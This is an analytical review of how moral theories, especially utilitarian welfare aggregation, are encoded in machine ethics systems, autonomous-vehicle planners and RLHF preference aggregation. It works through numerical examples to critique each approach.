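*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes Jeremy, a program that applies Bentham's theory that the right act is the one likely to produce the most net pleasure. The user enters the possible actions and the people each one affects, then chooses one of five levels of pleasure or displeasure and one of three likelihoods for each person. Jeremy converts the levels to 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, and the likelihoods to 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. It multiplies the two numbers for each person, adds up the products for each action, and returns the action with the highest total.

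Suppose an action is very likely to be somewhat pleasurable for three people and very displeasurable for a fourth. Its score is 3 × 0.8 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.8, so it beats doing nothing, which scores 0. The score is the same whether the fourth person gets a bad meal or suffers torture, because the scale stops at −2. An outcome that is "not very likely" is assigned a probability of 0.2 whether its chance is one in ten or one in a million. A finer scale would reduce both problems, but the user would have to supply much more precise estimates.

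Anderson and colleagues argued that a machine with the same data as a person could follow utilitarianism at least as well, since it can do the arithmetic exactly, treat people impartially and consider every action. This is plausible, but getting the data is the hard part, and Jeremy's user has to supply all of it. They later abandoned utilitarianism because it can permit killing one person to save five, and built a program that learns from ethicists' judgements how to balance several duties.

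*The Utilibot Project* (Cloos, 2005) sketches a design for a household robot. Cloos takes well-being to be how fully a person is functioning. A wearable monitor would report the user's electrocardiogram, blood pressure, temperature, breathing and blood oxygen. Two probabilistic networks would estimate the user's health and the safety of the home, and a third would assign utilities to possible outcomes. The robot would then choose its actions by solving a Markov decision process, a model in which each action leads to new states with given probabilities.

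For example, a wet floor could cause a fall, so the robot would learn when the user usually walks through the kitchen and mop at other times. In an emergency it would call an ambulance, give the user aspirin and oxygen, and send their vital signs to the hospital. Cloos calls these responses non-threatening and recommends the aspirin for strokes. But aspirin can make a stroke worse if bleeding caused it, and vital signs alone won't reliably show whether there is bleeding. So even a robot with an excellent measure of health could do harm if its predictions were wrong.

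The first version would monitor only one person, so it would not have to combine different people's welfare. With one user, the sum, minimum and product of welfare all rank outcomes the same way. The design is therefore only minimally utilitarian until a second person enters the house, when someone has to decide how to count that person's welfare.

### Separating the good from the right

Changing the moral theory in a program like Jeremy means rewriting the program. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017), in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, tried to avoid this by dividing a logic program into four models:

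- **An action model** simulates what happens after each possible act.
- **A causal model** traces which events are consequences of which others.
- **A model of the Good** labels events as good or bad and gives them weights.
- **A model of the Right** uses this information to decide which acts are permissible.

The first two models contain no ethics, so a designer can change the moral theory without changing the description of the world. The program includes five consequentialist principles. Two are act and rule utilitarianism. Of the other three, one forbids acts whose consequences are all bad, one requires an act's benefits to outweigh its harms, and one selects the act with the least bad consequence.

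The programmer chooses what counts as good, which could be respect for rights rather than welfare. An event that affects people is then labelled bad in relation to each right it violates and good in relation to every other right. If there are ten rights and a killing violates only the right to life, the killing is labelled bad in relation to one right and good in relation to nine. The program also weighs events partly by how many people they affect, but that alone would not correct the imbalance. A designer who added up the labels would need to give the right to life much more weight than the other rights.

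Berreby and colleagues illustrated the program with a worked case, which Tolmeijer and colleagues classify as an informal evaluation. Such a case can show that the rules give the intended answers in one situation, but not that the programmer has chosen sensible weights for others.

Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel also put several principles into one program in 2017. Zhong and colleagues report that its utilities represented the number of deaths in life-and-death dilemmas, and the severity or benefits of consequences in a case about lying. In 2020 Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel turned to whole plans of action. Limarga and colleagues report that the 2020 work broke down complex principles, including Asimov's laws, into simpler ones, and that its evaluation focused on how much time and memory the checking requires.

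### Five principles for choosing a plan

Limarga and colleagues wanted a way to check whether a formal principle captures the moral idea behind it. They describe plans in the situation calculus, a logical language for actions and their effects. A fluent is a fact that can change, such as whether a building is on fire. A situation is a history of actions from a starting point *s₀*, and *do(a, s)* is the situation that results from doing action *a* in situation *s*. Axioms state when each action is possible and what it changes. A fluent is true after an action if the action makes it true, or if it was already true and the action doesn't make it false.

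The state of a situation is the set of fluents that are true in it, so two different histories can lead to the same state. Each moral principle is a rightness function for plans:

- **Utilitarianism** permits a plan if no available plan leads to a state with a higher goodness score.
- **Hedonism** permits a plan if the final state scores higher than the starting state.
- **No new harm** permits a plan if it adds no harm, except any that would be present after every available plan.
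- **Remove harm** permits a plan if it ends all existing harms, with the same exception.
- **Harm avoidance** permits a plan if no harm is present at the end, again with the same exception.

The first two principles need a number for every state, while the other three need only a list of harmful facts.

The running example is a fire on the top floor of an office building. A robot can evacuate the employees, extinguish the fire or call the fire department, and it can do several of these in turn. The employees will get hurt unless the robot evacuates them immediately, and the damage to the building grows until the fire is out.

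Suppose first that goodness is the number of uninjured employees. Utilitarianism then permits five plans: evacuating alone, or evacuating first and then doing one or both of the other actions in any order. Hedonism permits no plan, because nobody is hurt at the start and so even a plan that saves everyone can't raise the number. The principle compares the result with the starting state, not with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing.

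If the score also rewards extinguishing the fire, utilitarianism permits four plans. In each, the robot evacuates and extinguishes in either order, then may call the fire department. Extinguishing first ties with evacuating first even though it leaves employees injured, so the weights must make those injuries exactly as bad as the extra damage from evacuating first. Limarga and colleagues ask when such a trade could be acceptable, and suggest applying the safety score first and using the other score only to choose among the safest plans. This leaves the two plans that evacuate first, but it also means that no amount of damage could outweigh a single injury.

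The other three principles give different results depending on which facts the designer lists as harmful:

| Listed harms | No new harm | Remove harm | Harm avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries | The 5 plans that start with evacuating | All plans | The 5 plans that start with evacuating |
| Fire damage | All plans | The 5 plans that start with extinguishing | The 5 plans that start with extinguishing |
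| Both | The 5 plans that start with evacuating | The 5 plans that start with extinguishing | None |

Harm avoidance permits no plan in the last row because the robot can't do both things first. One plan avoids the injuries and another avoids the damage, so neither harm counts as unavoidable.

### The fifteen properties

Limarga and colleagues then checked each principle against fifteen properties. They based the first eight on the ethics literature and adapted the other seven from social choice theory.

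| Property | Requirement | Principles that meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Consequential equivalence | Plans that end in the same state get the same verdict | All five |
| Maximal welfare | No available plan scores higher than a permitted one | Utilitarianism |
| Aggregationism | Any plan that scores at least as high as a permitted one is also permissible | Utilitarianism, hedonism |
| Independence | A permitted plan stays permissible whatever the alternatives | Hedonism |
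| Beneficence | A permitted plan improves on the starting score | Hedonism |
| Positive responsibility | Plans that make the same new facts true get the same verdict | No new harm |
| Negative responsibility | Plans that keep the same old facts true get the same verdict | Remove harm |
| Harmlessness | A plan is permissible if all its harms also occur under some permitted plan | The three harm principles |
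| Consistency preservation | If any plan is available, at least one is permissible | Utilitarianism |
| Iteration | Applying the principle again to the permitted plans changes nothing | All five |
| Cut | Removing forbidden plans never makes a permitted plan impermissible | All five |
| Aizerman | Removing forbidden plans never makes another forbidden plan permissible | Utilitarianism, hedonism |
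| Chernoff | Removing any other plans never makes a permitted plan impermissible | All five |
| Sen | If two sets share a permitted plan, their overlap has no permitted plans except those permitted in both | All five |
| Arrow | If a smaller set keeps a permitted plan, its permitted plans are exactly those it keeps from the larger set | All five |

Only utilitarianism always permits at least one available plan, because among finitely many plans at least one must have the highest score, however bad they all are. (With infinitely many plans, there may be no highest score.) Limarga and colleagues doubt that a moral principle must have this property, since every option in a real dilemma may be wrong. That is reasonable as a view about morality, but a robot in a burning building will still do something, even if it only stands still. If its principle permits nothing, it needs another rule to choose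 what to do. A utilitarian robot avoids this problem, but its list of permitted plans doesn't show whether a plan is good or only the least bad of several terrible ones.

The harm principles fail the Aizerman property because removing options can make more plans permissible. When injuries and damage are both harms, harm avoidance forbids evacuating. If evacuating were the only plan, the damage would be unavoidable, so harm avoidance would permit evacuating.

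The paper names consequential equivalence, maximal welfare and aggregationism as the distinguishing properties of utilitarianism. However, a rule that never permits any plan also satisfies all three, because each property applies only if some plan is permissible. Replacing consequential equivalence with consistency preservation excludes that rule. Consistency preservation guarantees that some plan is permitted, maximal welfare ensures that it has the highest score, and aggregationism permits every plan that ties with it. Only the paper's utilitarian rule satisfies these three properties.

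### What the goodness function leaves open

Even this result shows only that the rule maximises a score. Suppose goodness depends solely on whether the company's chief executive is unhurt. The rule still has all ten properties on utilitarianism's list, because none of them refers to individuals. A plan in which the robot carries only the chief executive outside would score the same as evacuating the whole building.

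The properties' names make this gap easy to miss. Limarga and colleagues explain aggregationism as the idea that general welfare is the sum of individual welfare, but their formula only compares the overall scores of plans. They also say that consequential equivalence implies impartiality, but it applies only to plans that end in the same state. A state in which Ann is hurt and Bob is safe is different from one in which Bob is hurt and Ann is safe, so a score that favours Ann can differ between the two without violating the property. Ruling that out requires anonymity, which is not one of the fifteen properties.

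Welfarism is also missing, because the designer is free to choose the goodness function. Goodness could measure the value of the building, and one version of the example already mixes property damage with injuries. To encode utilitarianism, the designer would have to define goodness as the sum of everyone's utilities.

The paper's use of "hedonism" is also misleading, because the score does not have to measure pleasure. Requiring a plan to improve on the starting state is closer to satisficing, with the starting score as the threshold.

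In *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories*, Rautenbach and Keet (2020) specify whose interests count. They describe moral theories in a common machine-readable template, in which utilitarianism aims to satisfy everyone's preferences and egoism aims to satisfy only the agent's own. In one case, a railway's control system must decide whether to divert a runaway train from five people towards one. A utilitarian system diverts the train because fewer people die. An egoist system acting for the railway company also diverts it, because five deaths would hurt profits more than one. The verdict in this case would therefore not show which theory the programmer had used.

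### Distributing risk on the road

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a planner that estimates harm from data as the vehicle drives. It repeats four steps:

1. Generate many possible paths for the vehicle and estimate the risk that each path creates for every road user.
2. Sort the paths into four levels of validity, partly by whether they exceed a maximum acceptable risk.
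3. Calculate a cost for each path in the highest level that contains any.
4. Follow the path with the lowest cost for one time step, then plan again.

The planner can use a path above the risk limit if there is no better option, so it doesn't run out of permitted actions as harm avoidance did in the fire.

Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would cause. The probabilities come from a neural network's predictions of where other road users will go. Harm runs from 0 to 1 and comes from a statistical model of serious injuries in American crash data. One input is how much a collision would change each party's speed. If a 1,500-kilogram car travelling at 10 metres per second hits a stationary 75-kilogram pedestrian, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 9.5 metres per second and the car's by 0.5, by the formula. The model has separate equations for people inside vehicles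 and for pedestrians and cyclists, but age, gender and quality of life are deliberately left out.

The cost of risk combines four terms, each multiplied by a weight:

- **Total risk** is the average risk across road users, which is the utilitarian term as long as the number of people is fixed.
- **Equality** is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users.
- **The worst-off** is the greatest harm anyone could suffer, regardless of its probability, raised to a power γ of at least 1.
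- **Responsibility** is a deduction that gives less weight to risks faced by people who helped to create them, such as by breaking traffic rules.

For valid paths, the planner also adds costs for discomfort and slow progress. Otherwise it considers only risk.

Geisslinger and colleagues leave the weights to social consensus and used equal weights in their tests, but equal weights can make the planner prefer a path that raises one person's risk without lowering anyone else's. Suppose a path gives a cyclist a risk of 0.006 and the car's passenger a risk of 0.001. The average is 0.0035 and the difference is 0.005, which add up to 0.0085. A second path triples the passenger's risk to 0.003 and leaves the cyclist's unchanged. The average rises to 0.0045, but the difference falls to 0.003, so the sum drops to 0.0075. If the paths are otherwise alike, the planner chooses the second. This can happen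 whenever the weight on equality is more than half the weight on average risk.

Equal weights also don't give the terms equal influence, because the worst-off term ignores probability and so outweighs the others unless γ shrinks it. Suppose that on the first path each person has a 1% chance of a collision, with a harm of 0.6 for the cyclist and 0.1 for the passenger. On a third path each has a 3% chance, with harms of 0.5 and 0.1. The third path is riskier for both people, but its greatest possible harm is lower. If γ is 1, the first path costs about 0.609 and the third about 0.521, so the planner takes the third. If γ is 10, the costs are about 0.015 and 0.022, so it takes the first.

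The responsibility term also has a problem, because in the published formula the deduction is a sum while total risk is an average. With four road users, if someone were assigned a responsibility above one quarter, total risk minus the deduction would fall as that person's risk rose. The paper says the planner should never seek to increase a responsible person's risk without any benefit. Dividing the deduction by the number of road users would prevent this.

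Geisslinger and colleagues ran their planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, some recorded on real roads and others designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimises only the risk to its own vehicle, and a standard planner, which ignores risk. The simulated road users didn't react to the vehicle, so the tests left out responsibility.

Most risks were close to zero, so the comparison focused on the 100 highest values for each group of road users. Both planners that considered risk reduced it for everyone compared with the standard planner. The ethical planner kept its own vehicle about as safe as the selfish planner did, while substantially lowering the risk to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced higher risks than people in vehicles because collisions harm them more.

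The evidence from simulated accidents is weaker. Total harm to other road users was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, which the paper attributes partly to errors in the risk model and partly to the small number of accidents. The tests also didn't include a planner that minimises only total risk. Such a planner would protect cyclists too, since their risks count in the total, so the tests can't show whether the terms for equality and the worst-off made any difference.

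## What happens when a learning system is trained to maximise welfare?

In most hand-written systems, a programmer specifies the outcome of each action. A reinforcement-learning system instead learns from rewards, so a designer has to turn total welfare into a reward to make it utilitarian.

### Total welfare as a reward

The usual model of the task is a Markov decision process, which Cloos also chose for the household robot. It has five parts:

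- **States** describe the situations the system can be in.
- **Actions** are what it can do in each state.
- **Transition probabilities** give the chance of each next state, for every state and action.
- **A reward function** gives a number for each action in each state.
- **A discount factor** γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards.

"Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on how the system got there. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The system looks for the policy with the highest expected value of *r₀* + γ*r₁* + γ²*r₂* + …, where *rₜ* is the reward at step *t*.

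Total welfare fits this model because we can add over people and over time in either order. Suppose Ann gets 3 units of welfare this week and 2 next week, while Bob gets 1 and then 4. With γ = 0.9, adding by week gives 4 + 0.9 × 6 = 9.4. Adding by person gives 4.8 for Ann and 4.6 for Bob, also 9.4 in total. The system can therefore take each week's total as its reward, and any standard learning method will train it to maximise expected total welfare. This works only if the list of people is fixed and everyone's future welfare is discounted at the same rate.

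Roff compares reinforcement learning with utilitarianism, and the two are alike in that both maximise something. But a system rewarded for a company's profits solves the same equations as one rewarded for welfare, so a system's reward makes it utilitarian only if that reward adds up everyone's welfare.

### Welfare functions that need a memory

The same method fails for Nash welfare. Suppose a system gives one unit of welfare to either Ann or Bob in each of two rounds. One of them always gets 0, so the product of their welfare in each round is 0. If the system is rewarded with this product, every policy earns the same reward. But the product of their final totals is 1 if each person gets one unit, and 0 if one person gets both.

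Maximin has the same problem, since the minimum is also 0 in every round. A prioritarian sum is easier to misapply. Adding the square roots of each round's welfare works as a reward, but every policy then scores 2. Adding the square roots of the final totals gives 2 for (1, 1) and 1.41 for (2, 0). The first sum gives priority to whoever is badly off at the moment, and the second to whoever has done badly overall.

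To give each person one unit, the system needs a record in round two of who won in round one. Without that record, a system that always makes the same choice in the same state will give both units to the same person. It could instead flip a coin in each round, which gives both people an expected total of 1. But half of the time the same person wins both flips, so the expected product is only 0.5. As with the twins in Diamond's example, the designer must decide whether to apply the formula to people's expected totals or to their actual totals.

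Multi-objective reinforcement learning replaces the single reward with a list, here with one entry per person. One approach trains a separate policy for each of many sets of weights on the entries, then uses the welfare function to choose among the policies. Each training run has an ordinary reward, but the method can miss good compromises, such as (1, 1) for Ann and Bob. Unequal weights favour (2, 0) or (0, 2), and under equal weights all three outcomes score the same.

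Another approach adds everyone's running total to the state. The reward at each step is then the amount by which welfare, calculated from those totals, has just risen. Without discounting, these rises add up to the final welfare score. Suppose a service has four spare visits, each of which gives client one 3 units or client two 1 unit. The sum is highest if client one gets all four, for totals of (12, 0). The product is highest at 12, when each client gets two visits and the totals are (6, 2). The best use of the last visit depends on the earlier ones:

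| Totals after three visits | Product if client one gets the last visit | Product if client two gets it |
|---|---|---|
| (6, 1) | 9 | 12 |
| (3, 2) | 12 | 9 |

This memory can become large. If a service gives one spare visit a week to one of three clients, there are 1,431 possible sets of visit totals after a year. With ten clients there are about 17 billion, so a system would have to learn from a small sample of them and generalise.

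### RLHF as a way of combining preferences

Developers seldom train language models on direct measurements of anyone's welfare. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a single reward model to all the comparisons. They then train the language model to produce answers with a high reward, usually while limiting how far it can move from its original behaviour. The fitting step assumes that all the comparisons came from one person who chooses with some noise, whom Gölz and colleagues call a "mythical user".

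Real users disagree, so fitting the reward model also aggregates their preferences, and it doesn't generally do so in a way that maximises average utility. Aouad and colleagues show this with two types of user. Suppose 70% of users get 1 more unit of utility from a new answer than from the standard one, and 30% get 5 units less. The average change is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.8, so a utilitarian would keep the standard answer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first group picks the new answer 73.1% of the time and the second group 0.7% of the time. The new answer therefore wins 0.7 × 73.1% + 0.3 × 0.7% = 51.4% of comparisons, and the reward model gives it the higher score.

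Even if the minority lost 50 units instead of 5, the new answer would still win 51.2% of comparisons, because people who already reject it almost every time can't reject it much more often. A majority with a mild preference can therefore outweigh a minority, however large the minority's loss.

Aouad and colleagues also derive a formula for how much each user counts when the differences between answers follow a bell curve. The fitted reward is proportional to a weighted average of users' utilities, and each user's weight is the average variance of their choices. This variance is about 0.2 for a choice someone makes 73% of the time and about 0.01 for one they make 99% of the time. As a user's utilities grow, their weight shrinks at about the same rate, so their influence levels off instead of vanishing, though it falls far short of what a utilitarian would give them. Aouad and colleagues' conclusion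 that, in the limit, users who care most are ignored therefore seems too strong.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* that if the reward model can give each answer any score, this procedure ranks answers by the share of their comparisons that they win, which is a version of the Borda count voting rule. The ranking of two answers therefore depends on which other answers people saw, as well as on what people think of those two.

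### How much welfare can be lost

Gölz and colleagues use a method's distortion to measure the damage. Distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, for the population where this ratio is largest. To compare utilities between people, they assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone chooses with the same consistency, β.

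Some loss is unavoidable if each user makes only one comparison. Suppose β = 5 and just under 20% of users get a utility of 1 from one special answer and 0 from every other. The rest get 0 from the special answer and 0.1 from each of the others. Every answer then wins half of its comparisons against every other, so no method can identify the special answer, even with unlimited data. Its average utility is about 0.20, compared with 0.08 for each of the others, but if there are many answers, a guess will nearly always miss it.

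Making the majority's utility smaller brings the worst case up to a factor of

(β/2) × (1 + *e*^(−β)) / (1 − *e*^(−β)),

which is about 2.53 for β = 5. No method can guarantee a smaller loss from one comparison per user. With several comparisons from each user, a method might do better by using the pattern in each person's answers.

One existing method achieves this limit exactly. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) takes its name from Nash's work on games and does not use the Nash product. It imagines two players who each choose a mixture of answers, and looks for a mixture that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any other the language model is allowed to produce. The proof that this limits the loss is short. For utilities between 0 and 1, the Bradley-Terry curve lies between two straight lines, which gives

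*P*(*x* beats *y*) − ½ ≤ β × (¼ × average utility of *x* − *k* × average utility of *y*),

where *k* is about 0.099 when β = 5. Let *x* be the NLHF mixture and *y* the best one. The left side is at least 0, so the average utility of *x* is at least 4*k* times that of *y*, or about 39%.

RLHF has weaker guarantees than NLHF. If training can change the language model without limit, the worst-case loss is at most the square of the formula above, and for large β it can be at least about β. Gölz and colleagues suggest that β might be about 4.6, which would mean someone picks the worst possible answer over the best 1% of the time. The guaranteed share of the best average utility is then about 43% for NLHF and 18% for RLHF.

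Limiting how far the language model can move makes RLHF's worst case grow exponentially with β. The construction that proves this uses three answers, and here is a version with β = 5:

| | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 97% of users | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility for 3% of users | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.194 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| Share of comparisons won against the third answer | 3.2% | 3.6% | – |

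The third answer is best, but suppose the original model almost never produces it and the limit prevents training from changing that. Training can then only usefully choose between the first two. The first has over six times the average utility of the second and beats it in 71% of direct comparisons. But if the third answer appears in the data 200 times as often as either of the others, nearly all the evidence about the first two comes from comparisons with it. The second does slightly better in those comparisons, so it gets the higher reward. If developers choose the pairs to compare in a correlated way, RLHF's loss has no upper bound.

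The same results apply to leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two anonymous language models and the site fits one score per model. The top-ranked model may be much less useful to the average user than a lower-ranked one.

These are worst cases, and the ratio also depends on where zero is set on the utility scale. Adding 1 to every utility in the coin-flip example would raise the averages to 1.20 and 1.08 and reduce the ratio from about 2.5 to 1.1, but choosing the wrong answer would still lower average utility by 0.12.

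### Guarantees for each group

A good average can also hide a bad result for a particular group. Many services have some information about their users and can give different people different answers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) uses this personalisation to extend NLHF's guarantee to every group on a list at once, even when the groups overlap. Its algorithm keeps a separate mixture of answers for each group. It gives each user a blend of the mixtures for the groups they belong to, and updates those mixtures after each comparison.

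The first test of the new algorithm used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person and six groups, including one for the whole population and others based on age and coffee expertise. For the group that did worst, the best fixed mixture would have given 1.08 times as much welfare as the new algorithm did. The ratio was 1.28 for NLHF and 1.12 for choosing a coffee at random, so NLHF left the worst-off group further behind its own best option than random choice did. In a second test, a language model playing different personas rated six explanations of why the sky is blue. The ratios were 1.07 for the new algorithm, 1.36 for NLHF and 1.74 for random choice.

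The result is encouraging because the theory guarantees nothing when people always choose the coffee they rated higher, as the simulated drinkers did. However, the researchers picked the coffee groups partly by looking at a reserved sample of the ratings. The measure also treats one person's step on the rating scale as equal to another's. It compares each group with what was possible for that group, so it would not show that one group's best option was much worse than another's.

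### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues accept that nobody can recover average utility for every possible population, but argue that symmetry would make it possible. Symmetry means that for every user whose utilities differ from the average in one direction, another user's differ by the same amounts in the opposite direction. If two answers then have the same average utility, the deviations cancel and each wins half of the comparisons. Raising one answer's average raises its share above half, so the answer that most people choose also has the higher average utility.

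The sign estimator looks for utilities that rank the chosen answer higher in as many comparisons as possible, regardless of the margin. Standard RLHF also fits the sizes of the majorities, which distorts its estimates when users' preferences differ. Switching to the sign estimator changes only the loss function, so developers can keep the rest of their training process. Finding the exact optimum is computationally hard, so the method uses a smooth approximation.

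In a test of standard RLHF and the sign estimator, GPT-4o-mini played 200 personas based on long interviews with real people. The test recorded how likely each persona was to prefer one answer over the other in 43,834 pairs. Each persona's utilities were summarised as a direction in a space of answer features, and each method's estimate was compared with the average direction. An angle of 0° would mean a perfect match and 90° no relation. Standard RLHF was off by 63° and the sign estimator by 41°. RLHF ranked about 13% of pairs differently from the average utilities, compared with less than 8% for the sign estimator. The sign estimator did better even though the personas did not satisfy its symmetry assumption, which suggests that it can tolerate some departure from that assumption.

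The sign estimator can't tolerate every departure from its assumptions. In the example with the mild majority, it also picks the new answer, because that answer wins 51.4% of comparisons. That population is lopsided, with many small gains and a few large losses, and utilitarians most want to protect the minority in such cases. Like other Bradley-Terry methods, the sign estimator gives less influence to users who choose carelessly.

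### Unanimous preferences and majorities

Social choice theorists also test aggregation rules against axioms. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, considered reward models that score an answer by adding up its features, each multiplied by a weight. They checked two conditions:

- **Pareto optimality:** if everyone ranks one answer above another, so does the reward model.
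- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if some ranking agrees with a majority on every pair, and some set of weights can produce it, the reward model produces that ranking.

They proved that fitting the weights in the standard way can violate both. Many similar methods can too, including any that minimise a strictly convex measure of error satisfying one mild condition. The failure of Pareto optimality is surprising, because a reward model that can give each answer any score doesn't have this problem.

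A small example, adapted from their proof, shows how it happens. Two thirds of users like detail and friendliness equally. The other third dislike detail and don't care about friendliness.

| Answer | Detail | Friendliness | Value to two thirds | Value to one third | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.001 | 0.0015 | 0.0005 | 0.001 | −0.0001 |

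Everyone ranks answer 4 above answer 3. But the fitted weights are about 0.35 for detail and 0.17 for friendliness, so answer 4 loses more from its missing detail than it gains from being friendlier. The fit has to use the same two weights for every comparison, and the large differences between the first two answers and the rest mostly determine those weights. The violation here is tiny, but the reward model will apply the same weights to new answers, where the differences may be larger.

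Ge and colleagues designed a rule that satisfies both conditions using only people's rankings, so it doesn't compare the strength of different people's preferences. A utilitarian should welcome the first condition but has good reason to reject the second. In the earlier example, 70% of users rank the new answer first, so majority consistency requires the rule to rank it first too, even though the minority loses far more than the majority gains. A developer therefore can't treat these axioms and average utility as measures of the same thing.

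More recent work looks for fixes closer to current practice. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that violates both conditions less often than the standard fit. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) proved that Pareto optimality can still fail with more flexible reward models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and simple neural networks of any fixed width of two or more with suitably bounded weights.

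Changing the data works better. Hollender and Kraiczy recover Pareto optimality for feature-weighted rewards when the comparisons cover every direction in feature space evenly, the two answers in every comparison differ by the same amount, and some further assumptions hold. No group of comparisons can then dominate the fit. The guarantee also covers pairs of answers that nobody compared during training, though majority consistency can still fail. Real data won't be this regular, but developers could choose or reweight comparisons to get closer.

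The voters in Hollender and Kraiczy's main application are written principles, such as helpfulness and honesty, rather than people. This makes unanimity more common, since a few principles will agree more often than thousands of users. It also means the procedure doesn't have to compare people's welfare. Someone still has to decide how much each principle counts, and the result is welfarist only if the principles concern nothing but welfare.

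### Impact space

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, estimate each person's utilities separately, which none of these methods does, and then examine how a model's choices would affect each person. Their central assumption is that a person's utility is linear in a fixed list of features, so an option's utility for person *n* is the weighted sum of its features, with weights θₙ.

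A model faces many choices between two options. For each choice, let α be the list of differences between the first option's features and the second's, and let *p* be the probability that the model picks the first. The model's impact vector is the average of α × (*p* − ½) over all the choices it will face. Each entry is how much more of a feature the model delivers, on average, than a coin flip would. Person *n*'s welfare is the sum of these entries, each multiplied by the matching entry of θₙ.

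For example, suppose a model faces two kinds of question equally often. The options for the first kind differ by one unit of one feature, and the options for the second differ by one unit of another feature. The impact vector then has two entries, ½ × (*p₁* − ½) and ½ × (*p₂* − ½). Each can range from −¼ to ¼, so the possible vectors form a square. With more questions and features the shape is more complicated, but it is always convex, meaning that the straight line between any two possible impacts contains only possible impacts.

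Each person's welfare is a weighted sum of the entries, so total welfare is too. Utilitarian alignment therefore means maximising a linear function over a convex shape, which is a standard problem with known methods. Suppose Ann's weights are (4, 1) and Bob's are (−2, 1), so they agree about the second question but not the first.

| Method | *p₁* | *p₂* | Ann | Bob | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
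| Highest average welfare | 1 | 1 | 1.25 | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| Highest average with nobody below 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Follow a randomly chosen person | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without limits on harm, the geometry isn't really necessary, because the best model picks the option with the higher average utility each time. It becomes useful when a designer wants to protect Bob by setting a minimum level for his welfare. This minimum cuts the square along a straight line, and the remaining shape is still convex. At the best remaining point, the model picks Ann's preferred option on three quarters of the first kind of question. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that adding such limits is equivalent to giving more weight to the people who would otherwise fall below them. Here, the minimum doubles Bob's weight and leaves Ann's unchanged. The designer can set minimums for individuals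 or for groups. Raising the minimum as far as possible gives a maximin solution.

The advantage of the last row, where the model follows a randomly chosen person, is that nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that RLHF approaches this method if everyone labels equally often, the training questions match those the model will face, and people always choose the option they prefer. When choices are noisy, people can gain influence by exaggerating. In this analysis the trained model picks each option with its fitted probability, whereas Gölz and colleagues assume that training pushes the model towards the highest reward. With the mild majority, the first model would give the new answer 51.4% of the time and the second would always give it, so the two papers' results about RLHF aren't directly comparable.

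Wojtowicz and colleagues applied the methods to four sets of real choices. To check the central assumption that utilities are linear, they also fitted curved utilities, which let the value of a feature rise or fall at a changing rate. The last column gives the share of welfare lost by assuming linear utilities if the curved ones are correct.

| People chose between | Choices the linear model predicted | What people mainly disagreed about | Welfare lost |
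|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who need a kidney | 87.8% | How much features matter | 1.1% |
| Recipients of donated food | 79.5% | How much features matter | 0.9% |
| Language-model responses | 74.5% | Which features are good or bad | 4.0% |
| Groups of characters in trolley problems | 60.1% | Which features are good or bad | 1.7% |

The language-model data came from 2,387 people. Some of them did worse under the utilitarian method, RLHF and following a randomly chosen person than if the model had flipped coins. Setting a minimum level of welfare removed this harm, but average welfare fell further as the minimum rose. A small number of people caused most of this loss in average welfare, and leaving any one of them out would have made everyone else better off. Following a random person lost no more than a limited share of the best total welfare in any of the four datasets, because it was uncommon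 for a minority with strong preferences to face a majority with weak ones.

The curved model was clearly better than the linear one only for kidneys, where it predicted 89.1% of choices, and even there the two models led to almost the same decisions. So the assumption of linearity looks fairly safe in these cases. The estimated strengths of people's preferences are more doubtful, and the method relies on them to compare people. On the trolley problems, the linear model had an average error of 1.005 on new choices, using a measure that penalises misplaced confidence. Assigning a probability of one half to every choice would have given an error of 0.693. The fitted preferences were in the right direction somewhat more often than not, but they were much too strong. A utilitarian sum of these preferences gives extra influence to people whose preferences the model has exaggerated.

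Like Aouad and colleagues, Wojtowicz and colleagues cite Harsanyi's theorem although their utilities don't come from choices between gambles. A more basic problem is that the utilities belong to the people choosing who gets help rather than to those who would receive it. The people choosing between kidney patients were survey respondents, and the 19 people choosing between food recipients were stakeholders in the charity's work. The patients' years of life and the recipients' poverty count only as features that respondents may care about. Maximising "welfare" here means satisfying the respondents' opinions about who should get help, whereas a welfarist would want the patients' own welfare in the sum. If respondents all cared little about older patients, the method would give those patients little weight, and guaranteeing respondents a minimum level of utility wouldn't protect the patients.

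## Which structural features make welfarist theories easier to encode than their rivals?

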